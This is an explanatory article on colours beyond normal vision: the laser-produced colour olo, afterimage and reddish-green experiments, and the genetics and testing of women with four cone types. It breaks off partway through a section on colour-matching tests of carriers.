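People who try to imagine a colour past the end of a familiar series can't usually check the result, because no lamp, paint or screen can produce it. Researchers have shown people such colours by intervening in the eye or the visual system. None of these methods adds a type of cone. Some make the three usual types respond in proportions that never occur in ordinary vision, and others combine two colours at a stage after the cones.

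### Exciting the M cones alone

The sensitivity of the M cones lies between those of the L and S cones and overlaps completely with them. Any light that excites M cones therefore also excites L cones, S cones or both. To see what this rules out, we can ignore brightness and record only each cone type's share of the total response:

(l, m, s) = (L, M, S) / (L + M + S)

The shares add up to 1, so every combination fits into a triangle whose corners stand for pure L, pure M and pure S responses. Single wavelengths trace a curve inside the triangle, and a mixture of two lights falls on the straight line between their points. Doyle (2026) explains in *Decoupling Retinal Input from its Physiological Constraints* that the colours of normal vision fill the region bounded by this curve and a line joining its two ends. The area around the M corner lies outside this region, so no light, pure or mixed,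 can produce a point there.

In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) produced cone responses that ordinary light does not produce, by controlling where light landed on the retina. Their method, called Oz, works because a cone's response carries no information about wavelength. If a laser hits only M cones, only M cones respond, even though the neighbouring L cones would also respond to that light if it reached them.

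To do this, the researchers had to identify each cone as L, M or S. The three types look the same in an ordinary picture of the retina, so they used a scanning technique that detects how each cone reacts to light. They classified between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in each person, about 4 degrees from the centre of gaze, because the cones at the very centre are so small and tightly packed that even a perfectly focused spot of light aimed at one would spill onto its neighbours.

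During the experiment, a second instrument scanned the same patch of retina with nearly invisible infrared light, while a mirror that kept changing shape corrected the blur from the eye's optics. An eye drifts across many cones even when a person tries to hold it still, so a computer compared the incoming infrared image with the map 960 times a second and switched on a visible laser only as the beam crossed a chosen cone. The laser delivered about 100,000 tiny pulses a second. Participants bit on a bar to steady their heads and stared at a fixation point. The colour appeared to one side of that point, in a square 0.9 degrees across, about twice the width of the full moon. Using a single laser that normally looks green, the researchers could make the square look orange, yellow, green or blue-green by changing which cones received the pulses.

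To produce olo, researchers aimed to stimulate only M cones. The intended proportions of L, M and S were 0 : 1 : 0, and the colour is named after these digits.

### Matching olo

Five people with normal colour vision took part. Three were co-authors who knew the study's purpose but not which condition they were seeing. The other two belonged to one of the laboratories involved and did not know the purpose. The five made 222 colour matches in total. The Oz colour and an adjustable colour alternated in the same square, and the participant turned dials until the two looked alike. Every 30 seconds, a series of multicoloured patterns replaced the display for 15 seconds to prevent afterimages, which would have made both colours look duller.

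In the most important matches, the adjustable colour was a nearly pure single wavelength, the most saturated teal that ordinary light can produce. If olo had been an ordinary teal, participants could have matched it by finding the right wavelength and, if necessary, diluting that with white. Instead, everyone had to dilute olo. With white added, it matched wavelengths between 501 and 512 nanometres. In terms of cone responses,

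olo + white = single wavelength, so olo = single wavelength − white

Single wavelengths lie on the boundary of normal colour vision, so taking white away from one gives a point outside it. This is much better evidence than a description of how the colour looked. The argument also holds for people whose cones differ slightly from the standard, because single wavelengths lie on the boundary for them too.

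As a control, the researchers sometimes misplaced each pulse by two cones. The square then took on the laser's natural colour, as expected if the effect depends on which cones the light hits. Participants could tell which way a red line was tilted on an olo background, or which way a red dot was moving, but they could only guess when the pulses were misplaced.

The M cones were still far from isolated. Fong and colleagues estimate that only a third of the light captured by cones stayed in the target cell, while neighbouring cones caught the other two-thirds. Suppose that M cones make up 32 per cent of the patch, as they did in one participant, and that the stray light spreads evenly, as the researchers' model assumes. For every unit of light aimed at each M cone, an M cone receives

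1/3 + (2/3 × 0.32) ≈ 0.55

and an L cone receives 2/3 × 0.32 ≈ 0.21. The M cones thus get about two and a half times as much light as the L cones, whereas in ideal olo the L cones would get none. Participants saw a colour outside the normal range, but we still don't know how a pure M response would look.

Participants called the colour, olo, "teal", "green", "blue-greenish" or "green, a little blue". They consistently rated its saturation 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for nearly single-wavelength light of matching hue. Since 4 was the top of the scale, the ratings don't show how much more saturated olo looked.

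### Whether olo is a new colour

Some vision scientists doubted the claim that olo was a new colour. John Barbur of City St George's, University of London, said that it was only a more saturated green and that the work had "limited value", according to the NZ Herald. John Mollon admired the technical achievement, but in Gonville & Caius College's *Explaining the discovery of a 'new' colour* (2025) he described olo as a teal, or peacock green, more saturated than any people usually see. He thinks that it is not a new hue and that someone had probably seen the colour before.

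Neither critic disputes the colour matches. The disagreement is mostly about what "new colour" means. If every combination of hue, saturation and brightness counts as a colour, olo is new in the way a note higher than any heard before would be. But its hue isn't new, because participants easily described it as a green with some blue in it. Doyle, who co-wrote the study, says in her thesis that olo's saturation is beyond the boundary of normal colour vision, which is close to what the critics say.

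It is not known whether anyone had seen olo before. Mollon points out that a person who adapts to the complementary colour and then looks at a blue-green light may also see a supersaturated teal, and he says that only an experiment can show whether it would match olo. Fong and colleagues mention earlier methods of this kind, such as bleaching the pigment in the L cones with red light before showing green light, but object that the resulting colours depend on fleeting states of the eye and are difficult to measure precisely. That is a good reason to use Oz for measurement, but the earlier colours may still have been as saturated as olo.

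*Oz Vision* (Roorda, Doyle and colleagues, 2026) describes an Oz display that can cover more than 5,000 cones. The display can produce colours outside the normal range and imitate cone loss. In the experiments on cone loss, Doyle found that people could lose half their cones and keep 20/20 vision or better. She also suggests using very short infrared pulses to reduce the stray light, which would presumably bring olo closer to the M corner. Cones can respond to these pulses by absorbing two photons at once, and this response rises with the square of the intensity, so a neighbouring cone that received a third of the target's light would produce only a ninth of the target's response. Using Oz to imitate an additional type of cone is still a proposal.

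### Imagining a more saturated teal

Olo is the natural case for extrapolation. A person can line up teals from a near-grey to the most saturated one available, see how each differs from the last, and try to imagine one more step. They can start from the turquoise square that the researchers released as the closest match a screen could show.

Extrapolation is less reliable than filling a gap. Suppose someone knows two teals with saturations of 80 and 90, and their sense of each may be wrong by up to 1 unit. If they aim for the midpoint, (80 + 90) / 2 = 85, the result is wrong by at most 1 unit. If they aim one step past the end, the calculation is

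(2 × 90) − 80 = 100

and the result may be wrong by 3 units, because an error in the second shade counts twice and an error in the first adds to it. Two steps past the end, at (3 × 90) − (2 × 80) = 110, it may be wrong by 5. A person filling a gap can also check the imagined shade against a neighbour on each side.

The series may not continue in a straight line either, because hue shifts slightly when white dilutes a colour (the Abney effect). Fong and colleagues note that undiluted olo may therefore differ a little in hue from the wavelengths that matched its diluted form. Someone who imagined a familiar teal and turned up the saturation could arrive at a colour that was too green or too blue. Signals from cones also do not simply add up. Doyle describes an earlier experiment in which exciting two cones of the same type produced a more saturated colour than their separate effects would predict,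 while exciting two of different types produced a less saturated one.

The researchers had a better description of olo than anyone else, but they still had to look to find out what the laser would make them see. Ren Ng, who led the work at Berkeley, said that they expected an unprecedented colour signal but did not know what the brain would do with it. This doesn't show that they couldn't imagine olo, because they may have been able to picture a very saturated teal without knowing whether the laser would make them see it.

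If the step is small, imagining it is probably not much harder than imagining the missing blue, because the hue is familiar and only its saturation is new. People may again picture a familiar shade instead, in this case the most saturated teal they remember. Fong and colleagues did not ask participants to imagine olo before they saw it, but Oz could be used for the same kind of test as the artificial timbres. People who have not seen olo would imagine a teal and compare it with real ones on both sides of the boundary.

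### Churchland's afterimage colours

A person who stares at a coloured pattern and then looks away sees a similar pattern in the complementary colours. This afterimage is usually pale on a grey wall, but if the wall already has the complementary colour, the afterimage adds to it. In *Chimerical colors* (2005), the philosopher Paul Churchland used opponent theory to predict that people could see over-saturated colours this way.

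Suppose an opponent channel responds with −100 to the strongest greenish blue that a rested eye can see, 0 to grey and +100 to the strongest orange. Staring at greenish blue tires the channel in that direction, so for a short time all its responses shift by, say, +20. A grey wall now produces +20 and looks pale orange. An orange wall that would normally produce +95 produces +115, which no light could produce in a rested eye. Mollon's simpler way of producing a supersaturated teal works the same way in the opposite direction.

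Churchland was answering philosophers who deny that experience can be identified with brain activity. They complain that opponent theory only matches facts about colour that people already knew. That complaint fails if the theory correctly predicts colours that nobody had thought to look for. However, while someone who knows what orange looks like learns from the prediction that the new colour will look like the orange wall but more orange, someone who had never seen orange would learn where the colour belongs among the others, but not how it looks. The theory may well predict how qualities relate to one another, but this example doesn't show that it could convey a quality to somebody who had never experienced similar ones.

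As with olo, a person might imagine the over-saturated orange by extending a series of oranges, with the same risk of error. But here they could check the result without a laser, by imagining the colour first, then staring at a greenish-blue square, and then looking at an orange one. The comparison would be rough, because the effect soon fades and they must remember the imagined colour while staring at the greenish-blue square.

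### Red and green in the same place

Reddish green is a different case because it isn't a stronger version of another colour. Scientific American's *"Impossible" Colors* describes the usual model, in which redness and greenness are positive and negative values of a single signal, so no colour can have both. Red and green light shone on the same spot look yellow because they combine in the cones. To produce reddish green, an experimenter has to make red and green appear in one place without mixing the lights.

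In *On seeing reddish green and yellowish blue* (1983), Crane and Piantanida showed viewers a red stripe beside a green one. They kept the boundary between the stripes fixed on the viewer's retina as the eye moved, but let the outer edges move normally. The visual system stops registering a pattern fixed on the retina, usually within seconds. When the boundary disappeared, the colours spread into each other, and people could see the whole region as both red and green. A yellow and a blue stripe produced a region that looked both yellow and blue. In 2001, Vincent Billock and two colleagues reported similar results with colours matched for luminance, and argued that the opposition between hues is not permanently wired into the visual system.

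These studies had few participants and relied entirely on their verbal reports, as Livitz, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues (2011) point out in *Perceiving Opponent Hues in Color Induction Displays*. Someone who has just watched a red stripe and a green stripe merge might easily call a murky yellow-brown "reddish green".

Livitz and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by using an ordinary monitor. They placed a red diamond in a purple surround, which makes the area inside it look greenish by contrast. Because this green came from contrast, it could not combine with the red light in the cones. By varying the red and the purple, they made a continuous series from green to red. A comparison series without the purple went from green to red through ordinary yellow. Twenty-one people saw diamonds made of thin coloured lines in a grid, and ten saw solid ones. One of the authors took part in both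 experiments.

Participants moved along the series and marked where greenness disappeared, where redness disappeared, and where each first appeared when they came from the other end. While making these settings, they were never asked whether a colour looked both red and green. Suppose the series runs from 0 (green) to 1 (red). If greenness ends at 0.4 and redness begins at 0.6, the gap between them should look yellow. If redness begins at 0.4 and greenness ends at 0.6, the two overlap, and the colours in between look both red and green. Almost everybody had a gap in the comparison series, but about 70 per cent had an overlap in the series with the purple surround.

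The participants then named the colours they saw, choosing from red, green, yellow and blue. About two-thirds of those with an overlap described its middle as reddish green or reddish-yellowish green. Since 70 per cent of participants had an overlap, this was a little under half of all participants.

The gap in the comparison series shows that participants weren't simply using the words "red" and "green" loosely. But they may have been seeing two colours at once. Displays like these can look like a transparent coloured film in front of a background, and a person who saw a green film over a red surface, or the reverse, would truthfully report both hues. Livitz and colleagues reply that this explanation requires an extra transparent layer for which there is no evidence. They add that a blue diamond in the same purple surround looks a single colour, blue-green. The second reply is weak, because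 everyone agrees that blue and green can mix, and the question is whether red and green can. The researchers accept that they have not definitively ruled out the explanation.

The contrast method can't produce yellowish blue. Red and green lights add up to yellow, so contrast can add green to a red area without removing its colour, but blue and yellow lights are complementary and cancel to white. The evidence for yellowish blue therefore comes from the experiments with stabilised stripes, and it is weaker than the evidence for reddish green.

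If people do see reddish green, colour space needs a different shape. Livitz and colleagues suggest giving red, green, yellow and blue a separate dimension each, with values of zero or more. A colour could then have a redness of 30 and a greenness of 30, whereas the usual model subtracts one from the other and gets 0. Research with the Tsimane', who live in the Amazon, also casts doubt on the usual model. Conway, Malik-Moraleda and Gibson found that Tsimane' speakers readily picked out reddish and greenish colour chips but disagreed about which colour was neither. Under opponent theory, they should have chosen yellow. This is evidence against a universal midpoint between red and green, but it does not yet show that anyone sees a mixture of the two.

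### Imagining reddish green

No series of familiar colours leads to reddish green. A path from red to green through neighbouring hues passes through orange and yellow. The direct path through the colour solid passes through duller colours, none of which looks both red and green. People can easily picture a red patch beside a green one, or a green film over a red surface, but each image contains two colours rather than a single reddish green.

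A better instruction is the analogy that reddish green contains red and green as purple contains red and blue. People can understand this, and it may be all that Livitz and colleagues' participants needed to name the colour once they saw it. But it describes the colour without explaining how to imagine it. Purple seems easy to imagine by combining red and blue partly because everybody has seen purple. The fair comparison is with a child who has seen red and blue but never purple. Hume thought that children had to be shown orange, so he would not have expected such a child to be able to imagine purple.

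Whether people can imagine reddish green also depends on why they don't normally see it. If sensory imagining uses the same channels as seeing, and those channels subtract green from red, then nobody can imagine the colour, however carefully someone describes it. If red and green have separate dimensions, as Livitz and colleagues propose, the visual system can represent the mixture, but ordinary light doesn't make it do so. People might then be able to imagine it, but none of the participants had to try, because the purple surround produced the colour for them.

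## How a fourth cone type could add a colour dimension

Seeing olo or reddish green takes only the usual three types of cone. A fourth type could let someone tell apart lights that look identical to every trichromat. A *functional tetrachromat* uses four types of cone to do this. A *four-cone woman* has four types in her retina, whether or not her brain uses the fourth. Four-cone women are common but functional tetrachromats seem to be very rare, so having a fourth type can't be enough to make someone a functional tetrachromat.

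### Pigment genes on the X chromosome

A cone's sensitivity depends on its pigment, a protein that absorbs light. The genes for the M and L pigments lie side by side on the X chromosome. *Uniform trichromacy in Alouatta caraya and Alouatta seniculus*, a study of howler monkeys, traces both to a single gene that duplicated in the lineage leading to Old World monkeys, apes and humans. Mutations then gave the two copies' pigments different sensitivities.

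The copies are still similar enough to line up wrongly when an egg cell forms and the mother's two X chromosomes exchange matching stretches of DNA. If an M gene lies opposite an L gene during the exchange, they can form a *hybrid gene*, which begins as one and ends as the other. Its pigment usually has a peak sensitivity between those of the M and L pigments. Jordan, Deeb and colleagues (2010), in *The dimensionality of color vision in carriers of anomalous trichromacy*, sequenced a hybrid gene whose first four coding segments matched the M gene and whose last two matched the L gene. Its pigment probably peaks at about 545 nanometres, compared with 530 for M and 557 for L.

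A man has only one X chromosome. If it carries a hybrid gene in place of a normal M or L gene, he still has three types of cone, but two are unusually alike. This mild colour deficiency, *anomalous trichromacy*, affects about 6 per cent of men. Most of them have *deuteranomaly*, in which a pigment closer to L replaces M. The rest have *protanomaly*, in which a pigment closer to M replaces L.

A woman who has normal M and L genes on one X chromosome and a hybrid gene on the other has the genes for four pigments, including S, whose gene is on a different chromosome. In 1948 the Dutch physicist Hessel de Vries suggested that the daughters of anomalous trichromats must be tetrachromatic (Jordan and Mollon, 2019, *Tetrachromacy*). But four pigments make four types of cone only if they are in separate cells. If the same cones made both M and hybrid pigment, they would have a blended sensitivity,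 and the woman would still have three types of cone.

In 1961, the geneticist Mary Lyon proposed that each cell in a female embryo switches off one of its two X chromosomes at random, which explains the separation. The cell's descendants keep the same chromosome switched off, so every cone uses the pigment genes from only one parent. A control region beside the genes then determines which of those genes the cone expresses.

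The result is a patchwork. *What colour are your eyes?*, a lecture on the genetics of vision, describes how a carrier of colour blindness may see a coloured laser spot change colour as it crosses from one patch of her retina to another. In rare cases the whole retina uses the X chromosome from the same parent, and there are dozens of pairs of identical twin sisters in which only one twin is colour-blind. Patch size also matters for tetrachromacy. If the patches are large, a woman might have normal colour vision in one and anomalous colour vision in the next, but nowhere would all four cone types be close enough together for their signals to be compared.

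De Vries's idea became more plausible when researchers found that many female monkeys gain a dimension of colour this way. Most New World monkeys have a single gene where humans have the M and L genes, but the gene comes in several versions. Males inherit one version and are dichromats. About two-thirds of females inherit two different versions. X inactivation leaves only one version active in each cone, so these females have an extra cone type and are trichromats.

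### Two groups of four-cone women

About 12 per cent of women carry anomalous trichromacy, according to Jordan and colleagues. This is roughly what one would expect from its frequency in men. If 6 per cent of X chromosomes have the anomaly, the proportion of women with it on exactly one of their two is

2 × 0.06 × 0.94 ≈ 0.11

A much larger group has two versions of the normal L pigment. The versions differ at position 180 in the protein, where 62 per cent of L genes in Caucasian populations specify the amino acid serine and 38 per cent specify alanine. The proportion of women with one of each is

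1 − (0.62² + 0.38²) ≈ 0.47

The figure may be higher in some samples. In *The association between L:M cone ratio, cone opsin genes and myopia susceptibility*, 43 of 76 women with normal colour vision had L genes for two distinct pigments. Kimberly Jameson and colleagues have argued in several papers that such women may be tetrachromats, which would make nearly half of all women candidates.

Jordan and Mollon think carriers of anomalous trichromacy are better candidates. The two L versions peak only 4 to 5 nanometres apart, whereas a hybrid pigment can peak 12 nanometres from L and a similar distance from M. They also point out that strong evidence of tetrachromacy is rare, which would be surprising if the common L variants were enough to produce it.

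Most carriers don't have the ideal spacing either. Using UK census figures, Jordan and Mollon estimate that 3.9 million women carry hybrid genes but that only about 48,600 of them, or 1 in 80, have pigments 12 nanometres apart. They expect to find the best candidates among the daughters of men whose anomaly is so slight that they pass the standard tests for colour deficiency. These men are unlikely to know about their anomaly, and their daughters are unlikely to know they are carriers.

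### A match that a fourth cone breaks

A simple example shows what a fourth cone could add. Suppose that one unit each of a green, an orange and a red light produces these responses:

| Cone | Green | Orange | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| L | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Fourth type | 9 | 7 | 1 |

The numbers are invented, but researchers use lights of this kind, with wavelengths such as 546, 590 and 670 nanometres. We can leave out the S cones because they hardly respond to these wavelengths.

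An ordinary trichromat tries to match the orange light by mixing green and red. Let g, r and k be the amounts of green, red and orange. The mixture matches if it produces the same response as the orange in both types of cone:

M: 8g = 4k

L: 8g + 4r = 8k

These two equations have three unknowns, so one remains free. The trichromat can match any amount k of orange with g = k/2 and r = k. For example, half a unit of green plus one of red matches one unit of orange, and doubling all three amounts gives a brighter match.

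For someone who also uses the fourth type of cone, the mixture must satisfy a third equation:

Fourth type: 9g + r = 7k

Substituting g = k/2 and r = k gives 5.5k = 7k, which is true only if k = 0, meaning there is no light. So no mixture of the green and red lights matches the orange at any brightness. A functional tetrachromat would need another adjustable light to match it.

The extra equation matters only if it is independent of the others. A cone that always responded with the average of M and L would give 8 for green, 6 for orange and 2 for red. Half a unit of green plus one of red would then produce a response of 6, the same as orange, so the old match would still hold. The new cone would differ from both M and L but add no information to their combined responses.

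### Why spacing matters

If the extra cone were only a fifth of the way from L to the fourth type in the table, it would respond 8.2, 7.8 and 3.4. The mixture would produce a response of 7.5 and the orange light 7.8, so the equations would still have no solution except darkness, but the difference would shrink from 1.5 to 0.3.

A difference this small can be lost in noise. Photons arrive at random, so a count that averages N typically varies by about √N. If each unit stands for 100 absorbed photons, the closely spaced cone gives counts of 780 and 750, a difference of 30, when chance alone changes the count by about 28. The widely spaced cone gives counts of 700 and 550, a difference of 150, with random variation of about 26. Combining many cones or looking for longer would reduce the noise, but a closely spaced cone would always give the weaker signal.

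A gap of 4 to 5 nanometres can still be useful. Some anomalous men have L and hybrid pigments this close together, and Jordan and Mollon cite modelling in which such men can distinguish more colours in natural scenes than a dichromat, though fewer than a normal trichromat. But for these men the small difference is the only red–green signal. In a woman with two L versions, it would have to compete with the much larger difference between M and L.

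Even a well-placed fourth cone may make little difference to how someone sees a rainbow. In *Derivation of human chromatic discrimination ability from an information-theoretical notion of distance*, da Fonseca and Samengo (2016) calculated the smallest difference in wavelength that an ideal observer could detect from the photons absorbed by each type of cone. For ordinary trichromats, a version of the model that included mixtures of light accounted for about 87 per cent of the variation in a classic set of colour-discrimination measurements. Adding a cone between M and L barely improved the model's ability to tell neighbouring wavelengths apart, because the existing cones already cover that part of the spectrum. The extra cone would help with mixtures, as in the example above, where a single wavelength and a blend of two others look alike to everyone else.

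Besides spacing, the number of cones of each type matters: Jordan and colleagues point out that this varies between women, and a rare type may give too weak a signal. The amount of pigment in a cone also affects its sensitivity, because a dilute pigment responds to a narrower range of wavelengths. Two cones whose pigments peak at almost the same wavelength can therefore still respond differently. Researchers cannot determine all of this from a woman's genes, so they have to test her vision.

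### Weak and strong tetrachromacy

A woman might have a well-spaced fourth cone type but lose its signal on the way to the brain. Jordan and Mollon use the term *weak tetrachromacy* for having four types of cone but only three independent signals after the cones. In *strong tetrachromacy*, which is functional tetrachromacy, all four signals remain independent, and the person needs four adjustable lights to match every colour.

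To see how the fourth signal could get lost, suppose that a woman's visual system simply adds the fourth cone's response to L's. The combined responses to green, orange and red are 17, 15 and 5, so she has two equations again:

8g = 4k

17g + 5r = 15k

She can match one unit of orange with half a unit of green and 1.3 units of red. That is more red than other people need, so their match would look wrong to her. She still finds a match, though, whereas a strong tetrachromat would reject every mixture. An unusual match is therefore poor evidence of a fourth dimension.

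Her match is also less stable than an ordinary trichromat's. If a background light halved the fourth cone's sensitivity, the combined responses would become 12.5, 11.5 and 4.5, and she would now need about 1.17 units of red, so her old match would fail. An ordinary trichromat's match would survive a similar loss of sensitivity, because the two sides excite each type of cone equally and would still do so if one type became less sensitive. Jordan and colleagues note that weak tetrachromats may therefore be identifiable by matches that violate a standard law of colour mixing, under which adding the same light to both sides of a match preserves it.

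### Passing on the signal without new wiring

A special pathway is unlikely to have evolved for a cone that only some women have. Jordan and Mollon argue that the retina may not need one, because of how its *midget ganglion cells* work. These cells carry signals towards the brain, and light in the centre of a cell's receptive field has the opposite effect to light in the surround. In the middle of the retina, the centre takes input from a single cone. The surround probably takes input from whichever M and L cones are nearby.

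Such a cell compares its central cone with the neighbouring cones, whatever type the central cone is. If the central cone is an M cone, the cell compares M with the mixture of cones around it. If the cone contains a hybrid pigment, the cell compares the hybrid with that mixture, although nothing in the cell identifies the new pigment.

In the example, suppose the surround averages equal numbers of M, L and fourth-type cones. For orange, the average is (4 + 8 + 7)/3 ≈ 6.3, and a cell centred on the fourth type responds with 7 − 6.3, or about +0.7. For the mixture of green and red, the average is (4 + 8 + 5.5)/3 ≈ 5.8, and the cell's response is 5.5 − 5.8, or about −0.3. The cell therefore responds in opposite directions to two lights that produce the same responses in M and L cones.

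The cortex must still sort its inputs by cone type. It could do so through Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between cells that are active at the same time. Cells centred on hybrid cones would respond more like one another than like cells centred on L cones, so the cortex might gradually separate the two groups. However, the usual signal from the difference between L and M cones may be strong enough to mask the new one.

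### Mice and monkeys given a new pigment

Animal experiments support the idea that an added pigment can produce a new dimension of colour. Mice normally have only two cone pigments. In *Emergence of novel color vision in mice*, Jacobs, Williams and colleagues (2007) bred females with the gene for a human L pigment on one X chromosome and the normal mouse gene on the other. X inactivation then put the human pigment in some cones and the mouse pigment in others, much as it distributes pigments among cones in four-cone women.

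The mice had to choose which of three panels was lit differently from the other two, and received a drop of soy milk if they were right. According to UCSB's *Genetic Modification Enables Mice to See New Colors* (2007), mice with both pigments chose correctly in 80 per cent of trials, while normal mice did so in a third, the rate expected from guessing. The result is more impressive because mouse neurons pool signals from several cones, which, Bonner notes in *Chemistry World*, might have been expected to destroy the information about wavelength.

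Phillips reports in *New clues to why we see red* that two female mice with both pigments failed the test and had unusually unequal numbers of the two types of cone. The mice needed thousands of training trials. They could learn to use the new signal when a reward depended on it, but this doesn't show that they would have learned to do so in ordinary life.

Mice with the extra pigment have it throughout their development, but a pigment can also be added in adulthood. In *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates*, Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues (2009) injected a virus carrying the human L pigment gene behind the retinas of two adult squirrel monkeys that had been red–green colour-blind from birth. An estimated 15 to 36 per cent of the monkeys' M cones began to make L pigment as well as M pigment, which gave them a third type of cone.

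The monkeys had to touch a patch of coloured dots among grey ones, and the dots varied in size and brightness so that the monkeys could find the patch only by its colour. Before treatment, the researchers tested them on 16 hues three times over more than a year, and the monkeys never distinguished a certain blue-green or red-violet from grey. About 20 weeks after the injections they began to succeed, and the improvement lasted for more than two years. They needed more saturated colours than a naturally trichromatic female did, but they could also tell the blue-green from the red-violet.

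Mancuso and colleagues tested more wavelengths to check whether the monkeys had only begun to confuse different colours with grey, without gaining a new colour dimension. A dichromat with S and L cones confuses a slightly different blue-green with grey than a dichromat with S and M cones does. The extra wavelengths covered the whole range in which the confusion could have moved, and the monkeys distinguished all of them from grey, which is good evidence that they had become trichromats.

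Mancuso and colleagues conclude that the monkeys' brains needed no rewiring, because their colour vision improved at about the time the new gene became strongly active. They suggest that existing circuits comparing S with M cones split into two kinds, since some M cones now had a different sensitivity. But the timing doesn't rule out learning. The gene became active gradually over months, and the monkeys practised daily, so a few weeks of learning could have gone unnoticed. The experiment also cannot show whether the monkeys experienced red and green for the first time or used familiar qualities to make new distinctions, and the researchers say they cannot know which.

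These animals went from two colour dimensions to three by gaining a full human L pigment. A woman with four cone types would have to go from three to four with a pigment whose peak sensitivity lies between those of two others. A closer parallel is the female macaque with a hybrid gene on one X chromosome. *Color Perception in Protanomalous Female Macaca fascicularis* reports that such macaques passed a colour-blindness test, like trichromats, and found camouflaged patterns, like colour-blind macaques. But the sample was very small, and neither task requires four independent signals.

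### Learning a fourth dimension from natural scenes

A four-cone woman needs both a suitable retina and surroundings in which the fourth cone's signal varies independently of the others. In the example above, a cone that always responded with the average of M and L added nothing. A cone with its own sensitivity could also add almost nothing if nearly everything in view produced a response close to that average. The cortex would then be unlikely to treat its signal as separate.

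Wachtler, Doi, Lee and Sejnowski modelled this problem in 2007 and, according to Jordan and colleagues, concluded that natural scenes contain too little information for a brain to learn the signals of a fourth type of cone without instruction. The mice, by contrast, were rewarded when they chose correctly.

Kotani and Ng investigated the same problem by simulating both the eye and the cortex. Their artificial retina has 65,536 cones and drifts over photographs that record the full spectrum of each point. The model of the cortex has only the resulting nerve signals to work from. It tries to predict how the signals will change after a small eye movement, in three steps:

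1. It converts the current signals into an internal image.
2. It shifts the image to allow for the eye movement.
3. It converts the shifted image back into nerve signals and compares them with the real ones.

To predict well, the model has to infer each cone's position and type, because the same point in the scene produces different signals in different types of cone. It can represent many dimensions of colour but uses only as many as it needs. Kotani and Ng measured this number by simulating the matching experiment and counting the adjustable lights needed for a match. With a normal retina, the model's colour vision went from one dimension to two and then to three. When they added a third type of cone to a dichromatic retina, as in the squirrel monkeys, the model's colour vision stayed two-dimensional at first and became three-dimensional after further learning.

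Kotani and Ng compared two options for the fourth cone, a pigeon cone with peak sensitivity at 506 nanometres and a human hybrid cone with peak sensitivity at 545. They used three sets of images: 900 photographs of everyday scenes, the same photographs with 100 patches of colours chosen to stimulate four types of cone differently, and the same photographs with 100 idealised patches in which the response of each type of cone could take any value.

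The pigeon cone produced four dimensions with all three sets, but the human cone did so only with the idealised patches. Even adding colours designed for a tetrachromat wasn't enough for the human cone. The idealised patches required cone responses that no paint or lamp could produce, because the sensitivities of the M, hybrid and L cones overlap so much.

This supports Wachtler and colleagues' conclusion and is discouraging for most four-cone women. But it can't apply to all of them if even one is a strong tetrachromat, and there is one convincing candidate. The simulated pigments were 15 nanometres apart, slightly better than her estimated spacing, so spacing alone doesn't explain why she would succeed where the model fails. A real brain may learn more efficiently than the model, or from experience the model lacks, such as years of needing to tell particular objects apart. The number of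 cones of each type may also matter.

### Imitating a fourth cone

Researchers could use Oz to test some of this in people with only three cone types, since it controls how much light each cone receives. Fong and colleagues propose treating some of a trichromat's cones as if they contained a new pigment. For example, researchers could choose a third of the L cones in a patch of retina and stimulate them to respond like the fourth type in the example. For orange, the M cones would receive 4, the ordinary L cones 8 and the chosen cones 7. For the mixture of green and red, the M and ordinary L cones would receive the same amounts as before, but the chosen cones would receive 5.5.

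At first, the brain would presumably treat the chosen cones as L cones. The person might notice that one square looked slightly less red, or slightly speckled, without seeing a fourth colour dimension. The researchers would therefore need to let the person adjust the redness, blueness and brightness of one square to match the other. If no adjustment worked and both squares looked uniform, the person would be using a fourth signal and, unlike a squirrel monkey, could describe the difference.

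Oz could also produce the combinations that worked in Kotani and Ng's simulation, by controlling each cone type separately. If people gained a fourth colour dimension from those combinations but not from imitations of natural scenes, this would suggest that the colours in our surroundings keep four-cone women from gaining one.

A positive result would be hard to get with the present equipment. Because of the stray light, the chosen cones would differ from their neighbours by only about a third of the intended amount (0.5 instead of 1.5 in the example). If learning takes weeks of ordinary seeing, a few sessions in the apparatus may not be enough, so a failure wouldn't show that the adult brain can't learn.

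Filters could give people much longer practice. *Design considerations for the enhancement of human color vision* describes a pair of filters, one for each eye, that make the S cones in the two eyes respond differently to the same light, so that the eyes together have roughly four effective cone types. The brain would have to compare signals between the eyes rather than between neighbouring cones, and the paper does not establish whether people can learn to do this.

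## What tests of women with four cone types have found

Only behavioural tests can show whether a woman's brain uses all the cone types that her genes suggest her retina contains. The basic test is whether she can distinguish two lights that look the same to every trichromat. But she may say that the lights differ for reasons unrelated to her cones, or tell them apart by brightness instead of colour if the test is badly designed.

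Most researchers have looked for women with four cone types among the mothers of colour-deficient boys. A boy gets his only X chromosome from his mother, so she must carry his anomaly even if her own colour vision seems normal. Testing him therefore gives a good idea of her extra pigment.

### Matches that some carriers refuse

In 1981 Nagy, MacLeod, Heyneman and Eisner reported on four women who were probably carriers. Their colour matches changed when the background changed colour, which would not happen with an ordinary trichromat, so they probably had a fourth cone type. But they needed only three adjustable lights to make matches, and Nagy's group suggested in a footnote that all four were trichromats. That would make them weak tetrachromats, whose fourth signal is lost after the cones.

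Jordan and Mollon (1993), in *A Study of Women Heterozygous for Colour Deficiencies*, looked for functional tetrachromats. They tested 43 women, 31 with colour-deficient sons and 12 who knew of no colour-deficient relatives. The best candidates were the 14 mothers whose sons had simple anomalous trichromacy. The other 17 had sons with more severe deficiencies. Most of these sons were dichromats, who lack a pigment, so there was no reason to expect an extra one in their mothers.

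The women adjusted a mixture of red and green light (690 and 546 nanometres) to match an orange light (590 nanometres). The mixture and the orange light alternated every two seconds in a ring about 10 degrees across. Each woman first looked at a bright light for two minutes to stop her *rods*, the receptors for night vision, from responding during the test. Rods differ from cones in their sensitivity to wavelengths, so they could have acted as an extra cone type.

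Eight of the 14 best candidates could not find a satisfactory match, while all 26 of the other women who took the test could. The eight complained that the hues differed. None described the blotchy field one might expect if their retinas were made up of large normal and anomalous patches.

All the refusals came from the group where the researchers expected them, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Still, a refusal proves little about any one woman, because two women who see the same slight difference may disagree about whether it is small enough to call a match.

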